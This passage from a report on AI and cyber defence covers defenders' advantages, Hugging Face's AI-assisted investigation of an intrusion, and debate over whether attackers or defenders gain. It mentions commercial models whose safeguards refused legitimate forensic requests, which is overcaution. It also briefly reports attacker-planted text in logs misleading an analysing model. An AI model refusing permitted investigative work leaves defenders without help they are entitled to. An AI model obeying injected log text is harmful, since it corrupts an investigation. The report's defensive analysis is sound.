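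None of the 15 defences has been tested against AI attackers, so the grades show how well each one has worked in general. Memory safety and compartments will probably keep more of their value than obstacles that rely on attackers losing patience. Researchers could test this by running the same agent against the same network with and without each defence.

### What defenders know that attackers don't

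A software maker has its own source code and the engineers to repair it, while the operator of a control network has the advantage of being able to learn what normal activity looks like. A pump controller might exchange messages with the same three computers every day for years. If it contacts a fourth, something has probably changed, and the operator can notice this without knowing which flaw is involved.

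Persistence can also make an agent easier to detect, because its failed attempts leave traces in the defender's logs. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a set of notes on guidance from the UK's NCSC in spring 2026, reports that AI attacks were setting off noticeable alerts on well-monitored networks at the time, though the agency did not expect this to last.

NCC Group's *International AI Safety Report* adds that defenders can use the best models openly, while attackers have to hide. NCC Group also points out that defenders report and fix the flaws they find, which leaves fewer for attackers. Hugging Face's experience in July supports the idea that AI helps defenders but complicates the claim about access to the best models.

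Hugging Face uses language models to sort through its security alerts, and these models connected the signals that revealed the intrusion. The company then had AI agents analyse the record of the attack. The agents reconstructed the timeline, identified the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would have expected.

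The best commercial models were no help with this analysis because the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The requests contained large numbers of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company. It now advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

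Open-weight models help attackers, but they also gave Hugging Face its only quick way to investigate. Few hospitals could run a large model themselves during an attack. They could instead apply in advance for verified access to a commercial model, or hire a security firm that already has it.

AI analysis brings its own risks. In one scenario that Lbath and colleagues cite, language models missed at least 40% of the alerts from real attacks. In another study, text an attacker had placed in the logs misled the model reading them. A hospital should therefore keep the original records and have a person check important conclusions, such as which machines are clean.

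### Whether attack or defence gains

Schneier, Adkins and Evron think attackers have long had the advantage and that AI threatens to "tip the scales completely". Their main reason is that defenders can no longer count on having time to install fixes. They also describe a more hopeful future in which organisations find and repair flaws in their own running software without waiting for the vendor. They call this speculation, and note that a customer's repair might be wrong or cause a dispute with the vendor over liability.

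The UK's NCSC has warned that frontier AI could shift the balance towards attackers, according to Futurescot, which also reports a plan to use AI agents in national cyber defence. But in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, NCSC representative Chichester says "attackers aren't omnipotent" and describes the new models as an opportunity for defenders. Anthropic expects defenders to gain the advantage over time.

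Much of the disagreement is about whether fixes reach the machines that need them. Finding a flaw helps an attacker as soon as they can exploit it, but helps a defender only after someone has written, tested and installed a fix. An optimist can point to Chrome, whose maker owns the code, employs the engineers and updates most users automatically. For software like this, making flaws easier to find may well favour defence, because the maker can find them before release and remove them everywhere within weeks.

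Better AI may make browsers safer but old industrial equipment more dangerous. The utility's unsupported controllers will never get fixes, so every flaw that anyone finds in them helps attackers. Even for its newer software, each published fix may show attackers what to exploit months before the utility can install it at the next shutdown. AI can help the utility map its network and watch for intruders, but it can't replace the outdated equipment.

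CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls on the US Congress to fund security work in vulnerable sectors, including open-source software, small businesses and local utilities. A grant for new controllers would probably reduce a utility's risk more than free access to a model that finds more flaws in the old ones.
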